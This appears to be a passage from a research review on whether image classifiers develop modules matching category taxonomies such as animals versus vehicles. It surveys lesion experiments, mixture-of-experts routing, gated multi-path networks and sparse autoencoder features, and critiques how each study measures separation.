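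The units most active for a class are not necessarily the most important to a network's accuracy. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* examines small convolutional networks trained on digits, Japanese characters and clothing. In the clothing network, the units most active for a class formed different clusters from those most selective for it, which responded much more to that class than to the others. Neither measure was enough to predict how much accuracy fell when a unit was removed. The comparison of clusters relies on viewing two-dimensional maps of the units, so it does not measure how much the groups differ.

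Some newer methods form groups in which the units have a clearer common function, but they need class labels. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) starts with images of one class and finds the pieces that activate each unit most. It identifies the most influential units in each layer and groups those that respond to similar visual features. The groups can help explain how a network recognises beagles, but a new analysis for trucks may group the same units differently. These groups therefore do not provide a division of the whole network that one could test for animal and vehicle modules.

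### Transformers and subspaces

Research on vision transformers gives some evidence of shared units, though it again starts from individual predictions. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for a path made up of one influential unit from each of the 12 layers of ViT-B-16. The method chooses units layer by layer, measuring how the probability of the correct class changes as the activations of all units chosen so far rise together from zero to their actual values. Images of the same category tended to share paths, and semantically similar categories had relatively similar paths. This supports the claim that related classes share more parts, although each path has only 12 units.

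The location of important units may also depend on how a transformer was trained. ViT-B-16 and a transformer that first learned to fill in hidden parts of images have nearly the same structure, and both learned to classify ImageNet images. But when units were scored one at a time, the most influential ones had almost opposite distributions across the layers of the two networks. Groups found in one transformer may therefore not correspond to groups in another.

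A network may also have modules that no grouping of units can reveal. In the earlier example of a rotated layer, animals and vehicles occupied separate directions although every unit responded to both. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) search for this kind of separation in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They try to place two functions in separate sets of coordinates, called subspaces, first by only regrouping the units, then by rotating the whole layer, and finally by applying a more general linear transformation.

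One study applied the method to recurrent networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks, and scored how selectively removing each part impaired its own task. In one type of network, the score was 0 for existing groups of units and only 0.08 after a search for a better grouping. It rose to 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 with a general linear transformation. Another type of network scored 0.59 with ordinary units. Failing to find groups of units therefore doesn't rule out modules in a broader sense, although the definition of a module used here requires actual units or connections.

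In vision models, Saha and colleagues found separate subspaces for content (what an image shows, including the identity of the object) and style (how it looks), even though the same units carried information about both. To find them, they trained a transformation on sets of images that showed the same scene in different artistic styles, or different scenes in the same style. They checked whether an image's nearest neighbours in each subspace shared its scene or its style. To look for animal and vehicle modules, one could train the same transformation on those superclasses, then remove each subspace and measure accuracy on both animals and vehicles.

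## Faces, objects and experts: separation that training produces or designers build in

Hod and colleagues grouped units by their wiring or joint activity and found that removing a group rarely caused damage concentrated in particular classes. Researchers have found clearer separation by training one network on very different tasks, and by selecting units that respond to very different kinds of image. Designers can also build parallel subnetworks into a network and let it learn which should process each input.

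### One network for faces and objects

A network trained to recognise faces does worse at recognising objects than one trained on objects, and vice versa, so the two tasks favour different features. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained a single network on both tasks without reserving any units for either. They ranked the network's filters (the sets of weights that each produce one channel) by their importance to each task, then switched off the highest-ranked ones. This showed that the network had developed largely separate systems for faces and objects. Networks trained on other visual categories also showed varying degrees of separation.

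These results show that training alone can produce separate parts in a network, but not that those parts correspond to categories in a taxonomy. Recognising faces requires telling apart individuals within one category, while recognising objects requires telling apart kinds that often differ in outline. The network may have separated these two ways of discriminating rather than people and things.

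An ImageNet classifier, by comparison, does the same task of telling kinds apart for both animals and vehicles. The evidence for separation there is much weaker. Gan and colleagues found nearly equal path overlaps for all pairs of classes, but Andrade and colleagues found links in AlexNet's late layers that served mostly animate or mostly inanimate categories.

Separation can also arise within a single category. *Emergence of Interpretable Functional Specialization in Neural Networks* (2023) studies networks trained to recognise both a person's identity and expression. Every image is a face, so any specialisation has to follow the task rather than the category. The paper also describes an earlier experiment with two separate networks, one for identity and one for expression, whose features became more orthogonal in deeper layers.

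### Face, body, scene and word units without labels

Category-selective units can develop even if a network never receives a label. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs using a method called Barlow Twins. The network processes two distorted versions of each photograph. Let Cᵢⱼ be the correlation, over a batch of photographs, between output i for the first version and output j for the second. Training pushes these correlations towards

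Cᵢᵢ = 1 and Cᵢⱼ = 0 for i ≠ j

The first condition makes the network give both versions the same description, and the second makes each output carry different information, but neither refers to categories.

To find selective units, Prince and colleagues borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to locate face-selective areas in the brain. They showed the network 288 greyscale pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, along with 144 scrambled pictures. They treated every position in a channel as a separate unit and counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other five kinds of picture. They chose body, scene and word units the same way, so no unit could belong to two groups.

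This criterion is fairly easy to meet. In the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of the trained network's units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, but so were 14.6% of the units in an untrained network. The networks differed more clearly in how reliable this selectivity was, since only the trained network's units kept their preferences on a second set of 400 colour pictures.

The test also doesn't establish that a "face unit" responds specifically to human faces. The object pictures in the first set showed only cars and guitars, so a unit that responded to any round shape with two dark spots, or to the face of any mammal, could pass as a face unit.

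### What the lesions damaged

Prince and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the network's last hidden layer to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet categories. On average, the correct category was among its top five predictions for 61.5% of images. They then set all the face units in every layer to zero and measured the accuracy on each category again, without retraining. They repeated this for the other three groups.

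| Units switched off | Categories that lost the most accuracy |
|---|---|
| Face | Several dog breeds, and objects photographed with people, such as "seat belt" and "cradle" |
| Body | Animals and articles of clothing |
| Scene | Some kinds of place, and large objects |
| Word | Insects, and objects such as "padlock", "wallet" and "dust jacket" |

The ten categories most affected by the face lesion lost an average of 53.2 percentage points of top-5 accuracy. Removing the scene units, by contrast, raised accuracy on those categories by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues chose the categories using half of the validation images and measured the losses on the other half, because using the same images for both would exaggerate the losses. The other groups of units showed similar dissociations.

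Differences in difficulty can't explain this pattern, because the losses from different lesions were hardly correlated across the 1,000 categories. The correlation was −0.21 between the face and scene lesions and averaged 0.02 over all pairs.

This is among the strongest evidence from lesion studies of ordinary image classifiers for modules that serve groups of classes. But the groups cut across the taxonomy. One includes dog breeds and seat belts, and another includes insects and padlocks, although the tree's main division separates animals from artefacts. Photographs of seat belts often include a person's face, and photographs of dogs often show the dog's face from the front, which seems to explain that group better than shared category does. Prince and colleagues suggest that the word units may have been available to respond to insects because ImageNet contains few letters, or that units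 that respond to thin lines may help with both letters and insects.

The size of the effect depends partly on how they measured it. They trained the linear classifier with a penalty that pushed most of its weights close to zero, so each category depended on only a few units and was more vulnerable to a selective lesion. However, the results also held with an ordinary classifier. They didn't retrain either classifier after the lesion, so the remaining units may still have contained enough information to recognise dogs.

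Setting activations to zero is less of a concern here than in many other lesion experiments, because units after a ReLU are often at zero anyway and it is normal for a face unit to be inactive when the image contains no face.

As a control, Prince and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen units from each layer, and the losses hardly varied between categories. This control matches the number of units but not their activity. It may also do too little damage in the convolutional layers. If face units cluster in a few channels, the face lesion silences most of those channels, while a random lesion leaves scattered gaps in many channels that neighbouring positions can compensate for. A stricter control would remove units in the same pattern of positions but from different channels. The contrast between the face and scene lesions doesn't depend on this control, since both remove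 selective units.

Units in different layers also seem to form connected routes. When Prince and colleagues silenced the face units in only the first five layers, the next layer's response to faces fell much more than its response to other pictures. The same happened with the other groups.

The more strongly a category activated a group of units before they were lesioned, the more accuracy it tended to lose afterward, with an average correlation of −0.57. A correlation of that size accounts for about a third of the variation in losses (0.57² = 0.32), so activity only partly predicts which units matter.

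### Telling faces apart and telling them from other things

A unit could help a network distinguish faces from everything else, or distinguish one face from another. Prince and colleagues' network had to do some of both because it was trained to represent each photograph differently from all the others, but most of those photographs did not have a face as their subject. They tested this network and an AlexNet trained only to recognise people against brain recordings from volunteers viewing varied natural photographs. The general network's face units predicted responses in one face-selective brain area with a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the face-recognition network.

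The comparison somewhat favours the general network, because the photographs showed all kinds of things. Prince and colleagues acknowledge that pictures of many different faces might reverse the result. Even so, the comparison indicates that a face unit in a general network isn't a small version of a face-recognition system. The separation Dobs and colleagues found between two trained tasks may therefore be a different kind of separation from the one between face units and scene units.

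Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, tested face and scene units in self-supervised networks on a wider range of pictures, which varied in properties including curvature, animacy, real-world size and spatial layout. The units largely reproduced the preferences of the corresponding brain areas. A scene unit with a preference for real-world size would help explain why Prince and colleagues' scene lesion impaired recognition of large objects. Several of these properties, such as curvature and layout, describe how a picture looks and can be shared by things that are unrelated in the taxonomy.

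### Experts in a vision transformer

In an ordinary network, every image passes through the same weights, even if many units are inactive. A mixture of experts contains parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each input. In *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021) added experts to vision transformers. In some blocks, they used 32 experts, with the same design but separate weights, in place of the small network that processes each image patch.

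If x is the list of activations for one patch, the router computes a weight for every expert:

g(x) = TOPₖ(softmax(Wx + ε))

Here W contains the router's learned weights and ε is a little random noise. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and TOPₖ sets all but the k largest to zero. Riquelme and colleagues mostly used k = 2. If there were four experts and softmax gave them 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03, only the first two would process the patch, and the layer's output would be 0.6 times the first expert's result plus 0.3 times the second's.

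Routers tend to overuse a few experts, so training penalises uneven use, and each expert can process only a limited number of patches. The patches will therefore be divided among the experts whatever the network learns, but training determines the basis for the division.

Balancing also limits how large a group one expert can handle. If ImageNet's patches are spread evenly over 32 experts, each expert receives about as many patches as 31 average classes would produce. The 120 dog breeds would fill almost four experts, and all the animals about thirteen. The design therefore prevents a single expert from handling all animals, although several experts could share them.

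Riquelme and colleagues trained a large network of this kind on about 305 million photographs, then trained it further on ImageNet. For each class, they averaged each expert's routing weight over all patches in that class's images. They also tested a somewhat smaller network by replacing its routers, one at a time, with routers that chose experts at random.

| | First expert layers | Last expert layers |
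|---|---|---|
| What the choice of expert follows | The patch's position in the image | The image's class |
| Weights of the two chosen experts | Both low and similar | Mostly near 1 and near 0 |
| Effect of one random router | Usually small | Large |

In the last few layers, each expert received most of its weight from a small set of classes, but no link between classes and experts was visible in the first layers. The classes and experts in each plot are sorted, which can make weak patterns look stronger, but the plots for the early layers were sorted too and showed nothing similar. Riquelme and colleagues show the link in heat maps and don't calculate a coefficient, so they don't measure exactly how it grows with depth. They found similar patterns before the extra training on ImageNet.

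The choice of expert matters most in the late layers. When Riquelme and colleagues replaced one layer's router with a random one, accuracy fell most for the second-to-last expert layer, followed by the last. The experts in these layers had therefore not all learned the same function, or it would not have mattered which of them processed a patch. Most earlier layers tolerated a random router, with one exception in the middle of the network. But accuracy fell quickly when they randomised the routers of more and more layers together, starting from the first.

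A random router disrupts the routing for every class at once, so it can't show that an expert is a module for its own classes. Testing that would require switching off a single expert and measuring the loss on each class. The result is hard to predict, because most images use most of the experts in every layer at least once. An ImageNet image in this network has 730 patches, counting one extra learned item, and each goes to two experts, which makes 1,460 assignments, or about 46 per expert if they were spread evenly. Two classes can therefore use nearly the same experts but rely on them to very different degrees, so counting shared experts would give an overlap near 1 and hide most of the difference.

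The link between experts and classes may also come partly from the background. An expert that processes only patches of water would have a high average weight for photographs of sharks, ships and scuba divers, so in the heat map it would look like an expert for those classes. Because the router chooses experts patch by patch, researchers could check this by averaging the weights for object patches and background patches separately.

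Riquelme and colleagues don't compare the experts' sets of classes with the taxonomy. Such a comparison would need care, because the 18,291 classes in the main training were organised in a hierarchy and each photograph had 1.89 labels on average. If some of those labels name broader categories, the network received information about the taxonomy that an ordinary ImageNet classifier doesn't get.

### Gates that follow colour and pose

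The effect of background is easier to see in a smaller design. Tissera, Wijesinghe and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Data-Dependent Routing in Multi-Path Neural Networks*, joined two copies of a convolutional network side by side. At several depths, gates mix the outputs of the two paths before passing them on. If Xᵢ is the output of path i, the input to path j in the next stage is

Yⱼ = Σ gᵢⱼ Xᵢ (adding over the paths i)

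A small network calculates the gates g from the average activation of each channel, so the gates change from image to image. The gates leaving a path add up to 1. Unlike a router that picks two experts out of 32, these gates usually send some of the signal to both paths.

Tissera and colleagues trained the network on the first 100 ImageNet classes and compared its gating of three photographs: a hummingbird against green grass, a hummingbird against the sky and an electric ray in the water. At the second set of gates, one gating pattern was similar for the sky and water photographs but differed between the two hummingbirds. At the sixth set, the gates were similar for the two hummingbirds and different for the ray.

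To find out what the gates responded to, the researchers looked for the validation images that opened each gate most and generated artificial images that did the same. The early gate responded to blue. Two gates at the sixth set responded to the body patterns of snakes and to the poses and patterns of birds. One gate at the seventh set responded to animals with a raised upper body.

They then plotted the values of the early blue gate and the later bird gate for all validation images from four classes. White sharks, which mostly appear in blue water, had high values on the blue gate, while sea snakes, scorpions and hummingbirds were spread over the whole range. Hummingbirds had high values on the bird gate, and the other three classes mostly had low ones. Images from the same class therefore take the same route at a gate only if they share the feature that controls it.

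The gates for birds and snakes look more like a taxonomy, but this network provides little evidence of one. In the usual numbering, the first 100 ImageNet classes are all animals, so there were no vehicles to separate from them. Tissera and colleagues examined a few selected gates and four classes, and did not measure how well the gates matched any grouping of all 100. Unrelated animals can also share a pose such as a raised upper body.

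Gating does seem to be useful to the network. Tissera and colleagues compared several designs on CIFAR-10 and report the best of three runs for each:

| Network | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One path | 0.55 million | 9.26% |
| Three paths, joined only at the input and output | 1.5 million | 9.41% |
| Two paths with fixed connections between them | 1.11 million | 7.89% |
| Two paths with gates | 1.11 million | 7.03% |
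| Three paths with gates | 1.67 million | 6.51% |

Adding parallel paths without connections between them did not help. Tissera and colleagues argue that such paths tend to learn the same features, which would fit Csordás and colleagues' finding that networks often learn a function twice. Most of the improvement in the two-path network came from connecting the paths, and making the connections depend on the image reduced the error by another 0.86 points. The size of that last gain is uncertain because it was measured from the best of three runs, which is a noisy measure.

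### What the separations follow

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, conclude from toy networks that dividing a network into structural modules doesn't in general guarantee that the modules will specialise in different functions. Modules specialised only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and they were more likely to do so when the network had very limited resources. Vision networks are far larger and more complicated, so these conditions may not carry over directly.

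They do suggest why faces and objects would separate more readily than animals and vehicles. In a network trained on both face identity and object recognition, the two tasks favour different features. An ordinary classifier learns animals and vehicles in a single task, and many of the same edges, colours and backgrounds help it recognise both. If separability is what matters, two vehicle tasks with very different demands might separate further than an animal task and a vehicle task with similar demands.

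Learned and built-in separation also provide different kinds of evidence. Dobs and colleagues' network could have used the same filters for both tasks, so finding separate parts was itself a result. In Riquelme and colleagues' network, the parts existed before training, so the result is how the router used them. Prince and colleagues' units fall in between, because the network developed the selectivity in training but the experimenters chose the four kinds of picture that defined the groups. They might have found equally selective units for dogs, wheels or water if they had used pictures of those instead.

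In both kinds of network, the separation matches object categories more closely in deeper layers. Riquelme and colleagues' routers shift from position to class, Tissera and colleagues' gates shift from colour to body patterns, and the share of selective units in Prince and colleagues' network rises from layer to layer. This fits the order in which Doimo and Alsallakh found that categories emerge in representations. None of these studies looked for nested parts, such as experts for mammals that divide into experts for dogs and for cats, so they don't show whether the final divisions form a tree.

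When the taxonomy and the content of the photographs suggest different groups, the network's groups match the content. Seat belts are grouped with dogs because of faces, and a hummingbird with a ray because of a blue background. Prince and colleagues' lesion data would allow a more precise test. In those data, activity before the lesion explains about a third of the variation in losses. If adding each category's place in WordNet to the prediction explained much of the rest, the taxonomy would have some influence beyond what the photographs contain. If it explained almost nothing, the apparent agreement between selective units and superclasses would probably come from features that members of a superclass happen to share.

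## Features of recent vision models compared with the ImageNet taxonomy

If a network represents categories as directions across many units, as in the earlier example of a rotated layer, no unit or group of units will match a category. Researchers look for such directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations using a few features from a large learned set.

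### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

The simplest kind turns a layer's activations x into a list of features z, then uses the features to reconstruct the activations:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, and z usually has several times as many entries as x. The vision network stays frozen while training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

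‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for every active feature, scaled by the constant λ, so only a few features are active for any one image. Instead of using this penalty, some autoencoders keep the k largest features and set the rest to zero. Neither kind of autoencoder uses class labels.

The rotated layer shows why this can work better than examining units. Its activations were (2.8, 2.8) for a dog and (−2.8, 2.8) for a truck. An autoencoder could reconstruct them from features that point along the units, in either direction, or along the diagonals. The table compares the penalty Σ z for these two options, assuming every feature's direction has length 1.

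| | Features along the units | Features along the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2.8 + 2.8 = 5.6 | 4 |
| Truck | 2.8 + 2.8 = 5.6 | 4 |

Both sets of features reconstruct the activations perfectly, but training favours the diagonal ones because they give a lower training loss. One diagonal feature is active only for animals and the other only for vehicles, although the units remain as mixed as before. These features could therefore be modules only in the broader sense that applies to subspaces, not as separate units or connections.

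### DINOv2 and the ImageNet tree

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared such features with the ImageNet taxonomy in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without class labels. Alongside the image patches, DINOv2 processes a class token, an extra list of numbers that collects information about the whole image. The researchers used ImageNet photographs to train a separate autoencoder on the class token at each of the 40 layers. Each autoencoder had 12,288 features, eight times the number of values in the class token, and was trained with λ = 10.

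For each feature, they listed the classes that activated it and found the smallest WordNet category containing all of them. The height of the feature is the average number of steps from its classes up to that category. Its ontological coverage is

coverage = classes that activate the feature / all ImageNet classes in the category

One feature in layer 24 responded to seven kinds of bird and had a coverage of 0.119, which implies that the category contained 59 classes. A feature that responded to both of ImageNet's whale classes and nothing else would have a coverage of 1.

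One unrelated class can lower the score sharply. If a feature responds to all 120 dog breeds and to teapots, the smallest category that includes them all also includes nearly every other class, so coverage drops from 1 to about 0.12. This feature is a nearly perfect dog detector, but its score is almost the same as that of the feature for seven birds. A feature that responds to a single class always scores 1, so the score is informative only for features that respond to several classes.

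In layer 24, most features responded either to one class or to many unrelated ones. Later layers had more features with high coverage. In layer 36, 90 features responded to several classes with a coverage of 1, including features for whales, sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, and warships. These 90 features make up only 0.7% of the layer's features. Even if each matched a different category, they would account for about a tenth of the 860 internal nodes that Doimo and colleagues counted in the tree.

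The increase with depth fits earlier findings that categories become separable late, but it has a second possible cause. The class token contains almost no information in the early layers, where a linear classifier cannot use it to recognise objects. The results may therefore show when information reaches the token rather than when the network first separates the categories. Training autoencoders on the image patches would help to distinguish the two. (The paper's discussion section describes alignment as stronger in early layers, which contradicts its own results.)

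The same group published baselines in a later paper, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025). The counts cover all 40 layers.

| | Number examined | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| DINOv2's own units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

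If units matched categories as often as features do, about 60 of them would have scored above 0.99, so the smaller number of units doesn't explain the zero in the last row. But units and random directions are weak baselines because their activations are rarely exactly zero for any image. The classes that count as activating them therefore depend on a threshold, which the first paper does not specify. A fairer comparison would calculate coverage for the classes to which each unit responds most strongly, using as many classes as activate a typical feature.

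These results also don't show whether the features respond to an object's kind, its appearance or its setting. Whales look alike, as do warships, and photographs of sharks and rays show blue water. Small categories are easier to match, since a feature for large dark shapes in the sea might respond to exactly the two whale classes. A match would be more informative for a category whose members look different, such as WordNet's coverings, which include umbrellas and roofs.

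### How size and sparsity split and merge categories

The number and breadth of features depend on the autoencoder as well as the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) scored features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Each feature's score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight given to images that activate the feature strongly. A high score means the feature responds to a narrow range of similar images. When people judged which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, they agreed with the score in 79% of cases.

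The table shows what happened when they changed how many features could be active for an image.

| Active features per image | Variation in activations explained | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

Stricter limits on how many features can be active at once produce narrower features and worse reconstructions. With a limit of one, the autoencoder only sorts images into groups. A "dog" feature and a "beagle" feature could never be active together, so their activity could not reveal a hierarchy even if the network clearly represented one.

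CLIP's own units averaged only 0.01, but this gap is weak evidence of a large advantage for the autoencoder. An ordinary unit activates at least slightly on almost every image, so nearly every pair of images counts towards its score. The score is therefore close to the average similarity of two random images and depends little on what activates the unit most strongly.

The features also depend on the autoencoder's size, and there is no obvious size at which they match the network's real categories. A large autoencoder can have a separate feature for each dog breed, while a small one may have to use one feature for both dogs and cats even if the network represents them separately. In CLIP's last layer, the average score in one type of autoencoder rose from 0.16 to 0.23 as the number of features grew from one to four times the number of units, then fell to 0.13 at 64 times.

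The sparsity penalty can also hide a broad category that the network represents. Suppose all animals share one direction, and dogs have another at right angles to it. A photograph of a beagle has a value of 3 along the animal direction and 4 along the dog direction. Two separate features would incur a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. A single feature pointing diagonally between them would incur a penalty of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so training favours a "dog" feature that already includes being an animal, and the "animal" feature does not activate for dogs.

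Researchers call this feature absorption. It would greatly affect Olson and colleagues' score. ImageNet has about 400 animal classes, so an "animal" feature that had lost the 120 dog breeds would have a coverage of 0.7, below both thresholds in the baseline table. The true number of broad categories in DINOv2 may therefore be higher than the counts. Repeating the analysis with several values of λ and sizes would show how much the 90 features in layer 36 depend on these choices.

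### Nested autoencoders

Some newer autoencoders, called Matryoshka autoencoders after the nested Russian dolls, are meant to preserve broad features by learning several levels of detail together. In one design, the first small group of features must reconstruct the activations alone, then together with a second group, and so on. This favors broad distinctions in the first group. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained such an autoencoder on CLIP's image patches, with 8,192 features in six groups. The smallest group has about 66 features and the largest has more than half of them.

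Another design keeps one set of features but reconstructs the activations several times, each with a different number of features active. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek used this design in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) to extract more than 120 concepts that passed their validation, though they note that not every feature matches a simple concept in their vocabulary.

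Pach and colleagues tested whether nested groups of features match a taxonomy. They used photographs from iNaturalist, which is organised by species, and gave the autoencoder as many features at each level as the taxonomy has kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each feature, they took the 16 images that activated it most and measured the depth of each pair's lowest common ancestor in the taxonomy. A depth of 1 means two images share only a kingdom, and 5 means they share a family.

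| Features in the group | Intended rank | Average depth of the common ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Kingdom (1) | 3.33 |
| 13 | Phylum (2) | 2.92 |
| 53 | Class (3) | 3.85 |
| 290 | Order (4) | 3.86 |
| 1,177 | Family (5) | 4.06 |

Pach and colleagues see a correlation between level and depth, but it is weak. If the last group matched families, its average depth would be at least 5. The measure makes broad features look narrow, because the 16 strongest images for an "animal" feature might all show birds. So the first groups may be broader than measured, but the experiment doesn't show that the levels correspond to ranks.

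In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds of autoencoder on CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4, a language model that also accepts images. They inferred the hierarchy from the features' activity, except in one design with a built-in hierarchy. They counted one feature as the parent of another if it was active at least 90% of the time when the other was, giving more weight to strong activations of the child. The autoencoders in the table each have 6,144 features, of which 64 are active for an image.

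| Autoencoder | CLIP: features in the hierarchy | CLIP: third level or deeper | DINOv2: features in the hierarchy | DINOv2: third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,120 | 80 | 833 | 102 |
| Nested groups of features | 1,012 | 2 | 428 | 0 |
| Nested numbers of active features | 3,341 | 1,147 | 1,976 | 315 |

Most of the hierarchies have two levels, far fewer than the path from beagle to animal in WordNet. The design in the last row produced more levels, but many of its features are nearly redundant. In CLIP, about 1,700 of them had a Jaccard overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling, measured over the images that activated each. Some of the extra levels may therefore contain near copies rather than finer categories.

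Absorption also persisted in a milder form. When a parent and its child were both active, the parent's activation was often lower when the child's was higher. The design with a built-in hierarchy didn't solve the problem either. Its parents were usually more specific than their children, and many of the children had no clear meaning.

A hierarchy built from features that are active together need not be a taxonomy. If most photographs of flying birds show the sky, a "sky" feature could become the parent of a "flying bird" feature. Grandien and colleagues found a sensible bird group in CLIP, but it also included angels, probably because of their wings, and it placed eggs under chickens. Another parent feature, "pool", included both swimming pools and billiard tables, which share an English word but belong to different categories. Such groupings are informative about CLIP, but they would count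 as errors in a comparison with WordNet.

Grandien and colleagues used the ImageNet tree only to check their measures. They treated each category as a feature that is active for its own images. In 94% of cases, a category's images were more alike than those of its parent category, so the measure of specificity works as intended. This check doesn't show whether the learned features match the tree.

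### Single units and the names people give them

An alternative is to name the units themselves. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automated this for several networks, including a ResNet-50. They collect the images that activate a unit most strongly and crop them to the relevant part. They then compute a representation of each crop with a version of CLIP and use the average to represent the unit. The unit gets the text label whose CLIP representation is closest to this average, or no label if none fits better than an empty one.

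More than 100 of the 2,048 units in the ResNet's last hidden layer received labels related to dogs. That is about 5% of the layer, while dogs make up 12% of the classes, so the count alone doesn't suggest a dog module. A map of the units shows animal labels in one region and transport labels in another, but CLIP determines the positions, so the map would show this separation even if the ResNet used animal and transport units together.

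Training also affects how closely units follow categories. In one ResNet-50, a unit responded to mop-like textures and helped the network recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. This unit crosses the main division of the taxonomy because the dog and the household object look alike. A more extensively trained version of the network had a unit specific to the Komondor.

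A unit's label can also leave out some of what the unit depends on. Dreyer and colleagues traced the units that the ResNet used to recognise oxen and found one labelled "long fur". It relied strongly on earlier units for grass, so they concluded that it responds to long-furred animals on green grass. An experimenter who counted this unit as evidence of an animal category would be partly measuring its response to grass.

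To test how such backgrounds affect the network's answer, they used artificial images of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees. The images contained no ox, but "ox" was among the network's five best guesses for more than half of them. Backgrounds or other misleading features also affected its answers for all 26 other classes they examined.

Pérez-Arnal and colleagues found that related categories share features, but the same caution applies, since photographs of related animals may contain similar fur or grass. Olson and colleagues offer some evidence that their autoencoder's whale feature responds to whales rather than their surroundings, because the image regions that influenced it most were on the whales themselves. Photographs of whales on land and of empty sea would test this more directly, as photographs of dogs on sand would for a "dog" feature.

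### When a set of features would be a module

A module for animals would have to be active for most animal classes and largely inactive for other classes, and removing it would have to reduce accuracy mainly on animals. High ontological coverage is evidence for the first two conditions. A feature with a coverage of 1 is active for every class in its category and, by Olson and colleagues' definition, for no class outside it. Such features exist for narrow groups such as whales or warships, but nobody has shown one for all animals. The hierarchies of Grandien and colleagues show when features are active together, but don't compare how the features are used inside and outside a superclass.

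None of these studies removes a superclass's features and measures the loss on every class. Pach and colleagues come closest. They intervened on CLIP inside LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP's vision network. They forced the activation of a "knife" feature below zero and asked LLaVA to describe a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board. LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils, and at lower values it left them out but still mentioned the strawberries. When they lowered a "laptop" feature, LLaVA described a laptop as a computer monitor and then left it out, but still mentioned a pencil holder.

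The effect was selective in both photographs, but they are only two examples, each about a single kind of object. A negative value also removes the feature and pushes the activations in the opposite direction, so the network might fail to mention knives even if it didn't normally depend on that feature.

A proper removal would subtract only what the feature contributes. If feature j has activation zⱼ and direction dⱼ, the new activations are

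x′ = x − zⱼdⱼ

This leaves everything else unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Replacing the whole layer with a reconstruction would mix the effects of the lesion with those of reconstruction errors.

Absorption and near-duplicate features could make such a lesion look harmless. Removing an "animal" feature would hardly affect the recognition of dogs if the "dog" feature already included the animal direction, and removing one of two similar features would leave the other in place. Researchers would have to remove the whole set of related features together.

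Removing every autoencoder feature that responds only to animals would probably ruin accuracy on animals and spare vehicles, even if no two animal classes shared a feature, because 12,288 features for 1,000 classes leave room for about a dozen per class. Cutting the separate output weights of each animal class would have the same effect, so the result would not show that animal classes share features. A better test would remove only the features that serve many animal classes, leave those that serve a single class, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing equally active random features.

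Some of the tools for this test already exist. Olson and colleagues trained a linear classifier on autoencoder features from DINOv2's last layer, and it correctly classified 83.8% of ImageNet images, compared with 83.2% for a classifier trained on the original activations. That autoencoder used a much weaker sparsity penalty than the one in the taxonomy study (λ of 0.5 instead of 10), so researchers would first need to match its features to the ImageNet taxonomy. They could then switch off the features for a superclass and record the loss on each of the 1,000 classes.

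## Cutting out class modules for reuse and transfer

If a network had a separate module for each class, an engineer could cut one out and use it alone, combine several into a smaller classifier, or replace one that works badly. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Qin and Chen, 2018) tried to cut a one-class detector out of VGG-16 for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

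### One-class detectors

Yu and colleagues cut channels only from the last six convolutional layers, which have 512 channels each. They scored each channel by multiplying its average activation on images of the class by the size of the gradient of the class's score. In each of these layers, they kept the 52 highest-scoring channels, about 10%. They set the constants in the output layer to zero and did not retrain the network. The cuts reduced the network from 59.0 to 11.4 megabytes.

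On average, a detector accepted 98.6% of the images of its own class and 11.0% of all other images. Because nine out of ten CIFAR-10 images belong to other classes, only about half of the images accepted by a detector with these average rates would belong to its class. Out of 1,000 test images, it would accept about 99 of the 100 images of its own class and 99 of the 900 others. On average, about two of the ten detectors would accept the same image, so combining them into a classifier would require comparable scores, not just a yes or no from each.

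Yu and colleagues describe the paths of different classes as almost exclusive but do not report how much the paths overlap. Ten separate sets of 52 channels would need 520 channels, slightly more than a layer has. Two random sets of this size would share only about five channels, so a small overlap would not be surprising.

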